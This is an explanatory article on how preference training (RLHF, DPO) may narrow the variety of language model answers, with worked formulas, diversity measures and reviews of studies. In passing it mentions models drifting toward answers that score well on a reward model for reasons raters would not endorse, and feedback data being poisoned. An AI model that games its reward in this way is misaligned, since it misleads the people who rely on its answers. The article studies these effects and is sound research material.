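# Does training AI models on people's approval make their answers more alike, and does it shape what users expect?

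## How models are trained on people's ratings

A person who asks a chatbot for a joke in two separate conversations may well get nearly the same joke both times. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for a joke about a thousand times between January and March 2023, in ten different wordings, starting a new conversation each time. The same 25 jokes accounted for more than 90% of the 1,008 they received. Four made up about half: the scarecrow who was outstanding in his field, the tomato that saw the salad dressing, the maths book with too many problems and the atoms that make up everything. The wording of the request made no noticeable difference.

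ChatGPT had by then been trained on human ratings. Companies collect these ratings from paid workers, visitors to public comparison sites and rating buttons in their own products, then adjust their models to produce answers that score well. The joke count cannot show whether this training makes a model's answers more alike or shapes what users expect. All 25 jokes appear word for word on the web, so the model could have learned to produce them often before anyone rated its answers.

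### From base model to assistant

A chatbot begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, until it gives high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. A base model continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by one of the developers of the open Tülu models, shows how a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI tuned from Llama 3.1, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

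Post-training is everything developers do to a model after the base stage. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) argue that it is needed because a base model captures the statistics of text, whereas a user wants something done. Many users' goals can't be written as a formula. The paper's example is humour, since there is no agreed test that a program could run to tell whether a joke is funny. A developer can, however, show the model good examples, or collect people's judgments and try to infer the goal from them.

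In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers, again by predicting the next token. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the template for ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples, most of them from human writers. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of which other models had written.

Ratings add information that examples lack, namely which of two answers is better. Usually, the model produces two answers to one prompt and a rater picks one. Much of the method's appeal is that people find it far easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. Some forms let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers often reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. The winning answer may still be wrong or bad, since the rater only judged it better than the other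 one.

### The reward model

A person cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, so the developer trains a second model to stand in for the raters. This reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that returns a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. To get from choices to numbers, developers rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

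P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B, r_A and r_B are the two rewards, and exp is the exponential function. If the rewards are equal, P is 50%. If A's reward is one point higher, P is 73%, and if it is two points higher, P is 88%. P depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula.

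Working backwards through the formula shows how a slight preference enters the reward. If raters pick a familiar joke over an odd one in 60 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting rewards differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and the reward model scores the familiar joke higher by that amount every time. The difference is the same whether every rater is inconsistent or six in ten always pick the familiar joke and the other four always pick the odd one. Lambert lists this as one of the gaps between theory and practice, because low agreement between raters may hide real differences between people, which the reward model then averages over.

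Bradley and Terry's formula is an assumption about how people choose, and Chaudhari and colleagues present it as one option among several. A better formula would not solve a problem that Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) class as fundamental in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward model learns what people approve of, and people can approve of answers that don't deserve it, such as ones that sound confident but are wrong.

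### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for straying

With a reward model in hand, the developer turns to reinforcement learning. The language model produces several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which still calls RLHF the dominant paradigm for aligning language models to human preferences, gives the standard objective:

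maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is an answer to it. π is the model in training, represented by the probabilities it gives to all possible answers to x. E is the average over prompts and π's answers, and r(x, y) is the reward. The reference π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) notes.

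The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that the model now gives. If the reference model tells two jokes equally often, a tuned model that tells one of them nine times in ten has a divergence of about 0.37, and one that tells only that joke has a divergence of 0.69. The number β (beta) is the penalty for each unit of divergence. A large β keeps the model close to the reference model, and a small β lets it move further to increase its reward. At the exact optimum, each answer's old probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to 1.

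Developers include this KL penalty because the reward model only approximates raters' judgments. If the language model is trained too hard to raise its reward score, it drifts towards answers that score well for reasons no rater would endorse. The penalty limits this by keeping its answers close to text that was already sensible. But when the penalty measures distance from the SFT model, it doesn't restore variety that fine-tuning has already removed.

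Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which its inventors published in May 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The derivation turns the optimum round. If the best model is a known function of the reward, then the reward is a known function of the best model: it equals β · log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In Bradley and Terry's formula that term cancels, because both answers share the prompt, and what remains is

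P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))]))

Everything on the right is now a probability from one of the two language models, except β, which the developer sets. The developer can therefore train directly on pairs of winning and losing answers, and any leaning among the raters still enters through the same formula. DPO is simpler and cheaper to run, and Meta used it for Llama 3, though Lambert reports that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in comparisons.

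DPO rewards only the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one. In practice, the probability of both often falls, with the rejected answer's falling further. Other answers must then become more probable, and some researchers suspect that these are answers that appear nowhere in the training data. How much this affects the variety of a model's answers is not well understood.

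Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also train a model toward raters' tastes. In rejection sampling, which Meta used for its Llama 2 chat models, the developer has the model write perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, keeps those that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the model on them as if they were ordinary examples.

### Whose approval, and rewards that need none

Paid annotators supply the most controlled ratings. They work through data firms, under contracts and long written instructions, and Lambert puts the price of a single comparison at a dollar or more. He considers it an open question whether they apply the instructions or their own preferences. They also aren't representative of users. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that it selected annotators for agreement with its researchers' judgments, and that roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals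 and roughly half were between 25 and 34.

On a public comparison site such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. Nobody pays the visitor or explains what a good answer looks like. The votes are mainly used to rank models, but rankings can also influence training. According to Lambert, the preference stage of Tülu 3's training did much to improve its performance on chat tests of this kind.

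Buttons in live products, such as the thumbs up and thumbs down in ChatGPT, record a user's rating of a single answer. Some products also occasionally show two answers and ask which is better. Whether a company trains on these ratings or only uses them to compare its models varies by product. Casper and colleagues warn that data taken freely from users can be biased or even poisoned. Unlike paid raters, the people who press these buttons use the model for their own purposes, perhaps every day. When they see only one answer, they can only judge it against what they already have in mind.

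Some rewards don't require human approval. When a program can check an answer, the developer can replace the reward model with a fixed reward for a correct sum or for code that passes its tests. Lambert and his colleagues named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in their 2024 work on Tülu 3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous with its reasoning model R1. A checker that looks only at the final number gives two correct solutions the same reward however they are worded, so the reward can't favor conventional wording. Many developers also omit the KL penalty in this kind of training because a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model. Without the penalty, the model can move further from its starting point, and a checked reward might narrow its answers for reasons unrelated to raters.

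Developers now train models on a mix of these signals. DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1 on worked reasoning, then put it through a long run of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples selected by rejection sampling, and finished with a run that combined rewards based on checking answers with preference-based reward models. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models, sometimes ten or more, then using them as teachers for a single final model. Ratings from other AI models, which cost less than a cent each, have replaced or supplemented many of the human ones. Lambert, whose September 2026 edition is the source for this account, adds that the leading companies have not released full details of their training, and that the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest models is unknown.

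Researchers therefore need a controlled comparison to tell whether approval ratings made a chatbot's answers repetitive. They can compare one model before and after its preference stage, or two copies that differ only in the ratings they received. The finished chatbot alone can't show whether the cause was instead the web text, the fine-tuning examples, a checked reward or a teacher model. Open projects such as Tülu 3 and its relative Olmo 3 make controlled comparisons feasible, because their developers publish the recipes and, for Olmo 3, the intermediate versions of the model. Outsiders had access only to the finished version of the 2023 ChatGPT used in the joke count.

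### The claim in four links

The suspicion that approval breeds sameness, and that sameness then breeds approval, runs through four premises:

1. Raters lean towards the conventional. Between two answers of equal merit, they pick the more familiar one more often than not.
2. Training on their ratings amplifies this leaning, until the model's answers vary less than they did before.
3. People who use the model form expectations around those answers, about what it will do or what it ought to do.
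4. These expectations feed back into later ratings, and so into the next round of training.

Each of these steps can happen without leading to the next. Raters may favour familiar jokes, but a strong KL penalty or a reward based mostly on something else can keep training from amplifying that preference. A model may repeat a joke across thousands of conversations without any user coming to expect it, because someone who asks for one joke doesn't see the repetition. Users may also come to expect the scarecrow joke but never rate it, or they may give it a thumbs down because they have heard it before, which would push the next model towards variety.

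Repetitive answers could also shape what users expect even if training on people's ratings didn't cause the repetition. If the web text alone had made ChatGPT repetitive, its users could still have come to expect the same 25 jokes.

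## What "uniform" and "conventional" mean, and how they are measured

When ChatGPT told the scarecrow joke again and again, its answers were uniform because they repeated and conventional because the joke was old. Answers can have either property without the other. Someone who suspects that training has made a model's answers more alike has to say which property they mean, what they are comparing the answers with, and how they would measure it.

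### Levels and layers of narrowing

Narrowing is a fall in the variety of outputs, relative to an earlier version of the model, another model or a group of people. Researchers can look for it at three levels. Within one prompt, they send the same request many times and compare the answers, much as Jentzsch and Kersting did with jokes. Across prompts, they send different requests and look for what the answers still share. For example, a eulogy, a cover letter and a product description might all open with the same kind of sentence. Between models, they send the same request to different models and compare the answers.

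Narrowing at one level implies little about narrowing at the others. Ten models could each tell a single joke every time, with no two models telling the same one. Each model would be as repetitive as possible, but a person who consulted all ten would hear ten different jokes. The repetition people notice also depends on how they encounter the answers. A teacher marking thirty essays might notice repeated answers to one prompt, while a user who asks each question once is more likely to notice a habit that recurs across prompts.

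At each level, answers can be alike in wording, in meaning, or in structure and viewpoint. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow like a stream" share almost no words but express the same idea. Two essays on whether a city should ban cars can make different points in different words, yet both list benefits, then costs, and end with a call for balance. Both pairs would count as varied on a test that measures only wording.

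Some narrowing of answers is welcome. Every answer to 17 × 24 should be 408, though a tutor might want several different explanations of that result. Variety is reasonable to want when a request has many good answers, as when a user asks for a name for the heroine of a story.

### Uniform without being conventional

If a model names the heroine of every story Isolde, its choices are uniform because they are all the same, but they are not conventional because the name is rare. Another model might draw evenly on the hundred most common women's names, which would make each choice conventional and the set varied. Chat models do reuse certain character names, but which stage of training causes this is a separate question.

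Answers are uniform when they resemble one another, so a researcher can measure uniformity by comparing the answers in a set. A single answer can be conventional, meaning that it resembles what people already write, and measuring this requires a comparison with human writing. Researchers usually use a base model as a substitute for that writing, since it gives high probability to phrases that people write often. An answer's probability under such a model is called its typicality.

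A text's probability falls as tokens are added, so researchers usually average the logarithm of the probability over the tokens. If a base model gives each token of an answer a probability of one half, the average is −0.69. If it gives each token one eighth, the average is −2.08, and the answer is less typical. Typicality depends on the base model's training text, so a phrase that is common among people who write little online may score as unusual.

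The first of the four premises, that raters tend to prefer familiar answers, is about conventionality, and the second, that training reduces variety, is about uniformity. Conventionality could lead to uniformity if a request has a single most familiar answer and training pushes the model towards it. But if a hundred answers are equally familiar, a model could satisfy raters and still give varied answers. We therefore can't tell from a low score on a diversity measure whether the repeated answer was a familiar one.

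### Counting words and comparing meanings

The oldest automatic measures compare wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) gives the standard calculation, which divides the number of distinct n-grams in a set of answers by the total number. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain six two-word sequences, four of them distinct, for a score of 0.67. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow like a stream" contain eight, all distinct, for the maximum score of 1. The second pair gets the higher diversity score even though both its sentences express the same idea and those in the first pair don't.

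The count also depends on length, because longer texts reuse more words. Some researchers therefore adjust it for the repeats they would expect, or compare answers in pairs rather than pooling them.

To compare meanings, researchers turn each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from the text. That model has learned to place texts with similar meanings close together. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For n answers to one prompt, the researcher averages over all pairs:

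average similarity = [2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ cos(z_i, z_j)

Here z_i and z_j are the embeddings of two answers, and the sum counts every pair once, so fifty answers give 1,225 pairs. Paraphrases score as similar, but no fixed cosine value marks where two answers stop expressing the same idea. Opposite claims can also score as similar, since "the city should ban cars" and "the city should not ban cars" share a topic and nearly all their words.

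Entailment-based diversity addresses that weakness. A classifier labels whether one answer follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Two answers that each follow from the other count as the same, and a contradiction counts as a strong difference. The measure suits opinions and factual claims, where viewpoint matters. It is less useful for jokes, metaphors and names, which rarely contradict or imply one another. It is also only as reliable as the classifier.

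### The Vendi score

An average similarity of 0.5 is hard to interpret. Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score is easier to understand because it adapts a measure of diversity from ecology, the effective number of species in a habitat. A habitat with four equally common species scores 4. If one species crowds out the rest, the score falls towards 1, even if a few members of the others survive. The Vendi score works the same way for any set of items, including texts, and nobody has to sort them into categories first.

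The calculation starts with a table K that holds the similarity of every answer to every other, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Dividing every entry by the number of answers, n, gives K/n. The next step is to compute the eigenvalues of K/n, which are n numbers, none below zero, that add up to 1. When the answers fall into groups that are identical inside and unrelated to one another, each non-zero eigenvalue is simply the share of answers in one group. The score is then

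Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

where λ_i are the eigenvalues, and zeros contribute nothing. The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread.

If four answers are all identical, they form one group with a share of 1, the entropy is zero, and the score is exp(0) = 1. If they form two pairs of identical answers, and the pairs have nothing in common with each other, the shares are ½ and ½, the entropy is log 2, and the score is 2. Four unrelated answers have shares of ¼ each, an entropy of log 4, and a score of 4. The table adds two less tidy cases.

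| Four answers | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Average similarity of pairs | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs with nothing in common | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| All unrelated | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0 | 4 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | ¾, ¼, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Every pair half alike | ⅝, ⅛, ⅛, ⅛ | 0.5 | 2.93 |

The sets in the last two rows have the same average pairwise similarity but different Vendi scores. One set contains the same answer three times and one different answer, while the other contains four different answers that are all somewhat similar.

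*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a benchmark of diversity measures, places the Vendi score among those that describe a whole set through its distribution, many of which also yield an effective number of items. That number depends on the similarity function the researcher chose. It reflects differences in wording if the function compares shared words, and whatever differences the embedding model captures if it compares embeddings. Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality.

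### Variety among answers worth having

Random strings of letters would score well for variety on most of these measures. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that variety matters only among answers good enough to use. They call variety among such answers "effective semantic diversity".

Their main test uses computer programs, because running a program shows what it does. They took 108 competition problems and removed the goal from each, leaving a description of the input and a request for some function that processes it. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. A program passed the quality threshold if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they returned identical results on all the test inputs, even if their code looked different.

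In its simplest form, the score is the number of different working programs divided by the number of programs written. If a base model writes 32 programs and eight work, all of them different, it scores 0.25. If a tuned version also writes 32 and 28 work, but half of those duplicate others, it has 14 different working programs and scores 0.44. The tuned model has more usable variety even though its working programs repeat one another.

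Shypula and colleagues found this pattern when they compared base, fine-tuned and preference-tuned versions of Meta's Llama models, including the Tülu variants. On measures that ignored quality, preference-tuned models were often less varied than models with only supervised fine-tuning. On effective semantic diversity they were more varied, and both kinds of tuned model scored higher than the base models. Among working programs alone, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the fine-tuned ones, so their whole gain came from writing more programs that worked.

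For most comparisons, the researchers averaged over pairs of programs instead of counting the distinct ones. Their printed formula counts a working program and a failing one as different. A model that failed half the time and otherwise always wrote the same program would score about 0.5, so the pair score measures usable variety less cleanly than the simple count does.

They repeated the comparison on 100 prompts for short stories, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to rate quality and similarity from 0 to 1. Each pair's score was the product of the two stories' quality ratings, multiplied by one minus their similarity. Suppose tuning raises the quality of both stories from 0.5 to 0.9 and their similarity from 0.4 to 0.6. The score rises from 0.15 to 0.32, although the stories have become more alike. As before, preference-tuned models scored higher than fine-tuned models on the combined measure,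 but their stories were less varied when measured by similarity alone. The judge was itself a tuned chat model, so its quality ratings may favour stories like its own.

Preference tuning also affected the layers differently. It reduced variety of wording and code structure in programs but increased variety of wording in stories. Shypula and colleagues describe the difference in programs as one of form versus content. A writer looking for usable ideas might therefore do better with a preference-tuned model than with a base model. The claim that training on approval makes answers more alike concerns duplicates among the good answers, and for programs the evidence here supports it.

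### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

Most real requests don't come with test inputs, so the largest studies rely on embeddings. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Artificial Hivemind* that chat models repeat both themselves and one another. They built a dataset named Infinity-Chat from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and chatbots. They took 37,426 suitable English requests to GPT-4 models, used a newer OpenAI model to separate open-ended requests from those with one right answer, and kept about 26,000 open-ended ones. These cover six broad categories, such as brainstorming, and 17 narrower ones. Human checkers agreed with the automatic labels about three-quarters of the time.

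The researchers then collected 50 answers from every model to each request in a smaller set. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. With sampling settings intended to increase variety, 81% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61% were above 0.8.

To compare models, the researchers pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models for each request and picked out the 50 most alike. If every model had a distinct set of answers, those 50 would come from a single model. On average, they came from about eight. In some cases, two models gave the same answer character for character.

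The study's best-known example is metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 25 models' answers in two dimensions and reported two main clusters, with most answers around "time is a river" and a smaller group around "time is a weaver". They didn't test base models, and they say they can't tell from their study whether the shared training text, the tuning or something else caused the similarity.

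A reanalysis in September 2026 disputed the example, the choice of baseline and the proposed remedy. The critics used new answers from 15 models and original answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared. Among 2,150 of the original metaphors, 90% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and only 3.3% to weaving. There were also 144 rarer images, or 78 after the critics removed a model that had answered with brainstorming lists. Several other methods of grouping the answers also did not produce just two clusters.

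Correcting the description doesn't make the metaphors varied. Nine in ten answers compared time to a river, which is more uniform than an even split between two metaphors would be. A 90 to 10 split between unrelated ideas has a Vendi score of about 1.4, while an even split scores 2. Time was also a favourable example for showing uniformity. Of the twelve topics that the critics tried on newer models, it drew the least varied answers from individual models.

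Their objection to the baseline affects more of the study. A similarity of 0.8 seems high only when compared with a lower figure, and Jiang and colleagues compared it with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which typically have a similarity of about 0.11. In such a pair, one answer might introduce an invented religion and the other explain what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same request, whether from people or models, will be more similar than that, because they share a topic and much of its vocabulary.

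The critics therefore built a stricter baseline from pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified these pairs first by clustering the embeddings, then by having Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read the answers and label the main idea. The typical similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second. Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from a shared request rather than a shared idea. The Vendi score would have the same problem. Four answers with four different ideas would score about 2.2 instead of 4 if each pair had a similarity of 0.7.

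Some of the effect remained under the stricter baseline. Depending on the method, 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas exceeded a similarity of 0.8, compared with 61% of the original pairs from the same model. High similarity was therefore two to three times as common as the request alone would explain. This baseline may understate the narrowing, because it also consists of model answers and any style the models share on a topic would raise it, but only a comparison with people's answers could show whether it does.

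The count of eight models among the 50 closest answers also lacks a suitable comparison. About 22 models would appear if it made no difference which model had written an answer, and only one would appear if the models had nothing in common. Eight is between the two, but nobody knows what number a group of truly different writers would produce.

The critics also showed that rewording a prompt increases the measured variety of answers, which weakens the original conclusion that a lasting fix must come from training. They take no position on whether the Artificial Hivemind is real, but conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish it. In a revision dated 6 October 2026, Jiang and colleagues describe the two clusters as visually prominent regions and use the unrelated requests only as a reference for scale.

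The critics' point about the river also concerns conventionality, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. A model that makes this comparison may do so about as often as people do, which would make it as conventional as its sources. Its answers would be narrower than people's only if it made the comparison far more often than they do.

### How varied are people's answers?

The workshop paper *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) supplies part of the missing human comparison. It uses 390 open-ended requests in 13 languages, which volunteers wrote and answered for OpenAssistant, a public project to collect training conversations. Most of the requests have at least three human answers. The researchers collected 50 answers to each request from 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

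Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. Switching models therefore gave more variety than asking the same model again, but less than asking another person. The difference between models and people held in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, in which the smaller models often produced incoherent text, which scores as diverse when similarity is measured with embeddings.

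Davey and colleagues justify comparing one model with several people by arguing that many users consult the same model, whereas they would otherwise hear from different people. The comparison may seem unfair, since no single person wrote 50 answers, but it is sensible for studying what users come to expect. To judge whether models resemble one another more than people do, readers should use the gap between 0.750 and 0.657, which is less than half the gap between 0.857 and 0.657.

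The larger gap remained when the researchers used two other embedding models, and when they counted shared four-character sequences instead of using embeddings. On that last measure, answers from the same model shared 27.5% of their sequences, compared with 13.3% for answers from different people. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', so the researchers also cut every answer to 500 characters and found nearly the same difference. They didn't run these checks on the comparison between different models, so length or the choice of embedding could account for some of the smaller gap.

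Three human answers per request give only a rough idea of how much people vary, and volunteers differ in effort and skill as well as in ideas. A careless one-line reply beside a careful paragraph makes the human answers look varied without adding a useful alternative. A quality threshold like Shypula and colleagues' would help, but Davey and colleagues didn't apply one. Their results make it more likely that tuned models vary less than people on open requests, but the size of the difference remains uncertain. The study also doesn't compare models before and after tuning, so it can't show that human ratings cause the difference.

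### When several answers are equally good

Jiang and colleagues also tested how reward models score answers that people think are equally good. A reward model that represents people's judgments faithfully should give such answers nearly the same score. Otherwise, training will push the language model towards one of them even though the raters did not prefer it.

To find such answers, the researchers needed more ratings per item than the about three that training datasets often have, so they collected 25. Annotators rated 15 answers to each of 50 requests on a scale from 1 to 5 and chose between ten pairs of answers to each request, for a total of 31,250 judgments. They often disagreed about which answer was better, even when the average ratings were close.

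The researchers then compared the human averages with scores from six leading reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models whose scores were based on how predictable each answer was to the model. The machine scores tracked the human averages less closely among answers of similar quality than across the full set, and less closely where the annotators were most divided. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people value equally.

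The drop in agreement is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because selecting answers of similar quality lowers the correlation however good the reward models are. If the average ratings in a group of answers all lie between 3.4 and 3.6, much of the difference between them is chance, and even a judge with perfect knowledge of people's tastes would agree only loosely with their order. Unlike a correlation, a more direct test would show how far apart a reward model's scores are when the human averages are the same, and whether the higher score tends to go to the more typical answer.

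## Why maximising a learned reward concentrates outputs

Suppose a reward model scores one good joke slightly above another, though most people wouldn't care which one a chatbot told. When a developer trains the chatbot to score higher, this small difference in reward can become a large difference in how often it tells each joke. The difference in frequency depends mostly on β, the weight of the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

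### What the penalised objective aims at

Without a penalty, a model earns the highest average reward by giving the top-scoring answer every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with raters who split 51% to 49% between two answers. The reward model correctly gives the first answer a slightly higher reward, so a model that fully maximises reward without a penalty never gives the second. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that such a model would repeat a single best answer even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

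With the penalty, the ideal model takes a different form, which a short derivation gives exactly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) contains a compact version. The first step is to write the penalty as part of the average over the model's answers y to a prompt x:

E[r(x, y) − β log π(y|x) + β log π_ref(y|x)]

The reward r is the same as β log exp(r/β), so it can join the starting model's probability inside one logarithm:

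−β · E[log π(y|x) − log(π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The product π_ref · exp(r/β) need not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), turns it into a proper set of probabilities:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

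Maximising a penalised reward thus amounts to pulling the model towards a fixed target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that researchers should ask whether that target is varied in the first place. If it isn't, more computing power and a better algorithm will only bring the model closer to a narrow target. ("Mode collapse" is the field's name for a model that produces only a few of the good answers open to it.)

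### From 60% to 98%

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real chatbot, since it sums over every possible text. It cancels, however, when we compare two answers:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

The reward gap is divided by β and then exponentiated, so a small β greatly increases the odds of the higher-reward answer. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the gap under the Bradley–Terry formula is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, and we count only these two answers, then at β = 1 the tuned model gives A 1.5 times as often as B, or 60% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.1, the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the model gives A 98% of the time.

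| Raters who prefer A | Tuned model gives A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the same result in terms of votes. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, its probability in the ideal tuned model is proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β). The paper puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so p is raised to a power between 10 and 100. These values mean little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

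The match at β = 1 depends on the starting model giving both answers equally often. If it already gave A 60% of the time, its odds of giving A would be 1.5 to 1. The same ratings would multiply those odds by 1.5, raising A's share to 69%. Xiao and colleagues prove more generally that standard RLHF doesn't reproduce the raters' proportions, even with a perfect reward model.

The starting model can also favour B, the lower-reward answer. If it gave B nine times as often as A, the tuned model would give A 14% of the time at β = 1 and 87% at β = 0.1. The two answers would be equally likely at a β of about 0.18. GX-Chen and colleagues tested for this kind of switch in a small simulation with two high-reward answers. The formula predicted that the model's preference would switch from one answer to the other at β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

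Comparing only two answers exaggerates the effect for longer texts, which have many possible answers. Suppose A and 1,000 other answers were equally likely before tuning, and A's reward is 0.405 higher than each of the others'. At β = 0.1, A becomes 58 times as likely as any one of them, but its share of all the answers is only about 5%. At β = 0.01, its share would be almost 100%. Tuning is therefore less likely to make a single wording dominate than to make one option dominate when there are only a few, as with a character's name or a position on a policy.

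### Synonyms and split opinions

Word choice is one such case. People rarely care whether a sentence uses "begin" or "start", so raters would split almost evenly, and Slocum and colleagues consider this variation worth keeping. If nobody had a preference and a reward model's only evidence on the pair were 100 comparisons, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 55 to 45 more than a third of the time. With a 55 to 45 split and β = 0.1, the tuned model would use the word that won more comparisons 88% of the time. Real reward models generalise from many related comparisons, which averages out some of this noise, but the formula amplifies the remaining noise as though it were a preference.

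Slocum and colleagues link this to the sudden rise in academic papers of words ChatGPT often uses. That rise fits their account, but it would also fit the explanation that the model learned the words from its fine-tuning examples.

When opinion is split, tuning can remove variety that people care about. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If raters' choices between any two answers follow these proportions and the starting model is equally likely to give each answer, a model tuned at β = 0.1 would give the minimum wage 99.996% of the time. It would give education and training about once in 25,000 answers, although one person in five prefers it.

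A chatbot can also respond by describing all four policies. Raters might prefer that response, and training would then concentrate the model's outputs on it. Every user would get much the same answer, but it would include the minority views. This example loses those views only if the model must pick one policy.

Amplifying the majority preference is useful when the minority is mistaken. Slocum and colleagues trained on a public set of ratings in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to error. Where raters made errors, amplifying the majority preference works like taking a majority vote. But the reward model can't distinguish these errors from real differences in taste.

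### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty's use of a single weight, β, for two quantities. One is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over its answers. The other is cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that were improbable under the starting model. The penalty equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so lowering β to give reward more influence also weakens the incentive for variety.

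Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, α. The ideal tuned model's odds are then the raters' odds raised to the power 1/α, multiplied by the starting model's odds raised to the power β/α. Setting α equal to β gives standard training. If β = 0.1 and the starting model gives both answers equal probability, the raters' 60% preference becomes 98% under standard training, 88% with α = 0.2, and stays at 60% with α = 1.

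Several experiments compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO on versions of Mistral-7B, an open model. Asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model kept giving the doctor the same name, gender and family relationship. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied more, but some stories broke down into fragments of code and invented words. Soft Preference Learning also increased variety, with far less damage to the text. It changes the relative probability of whole answers, whereas temperature acts on one token at a time.

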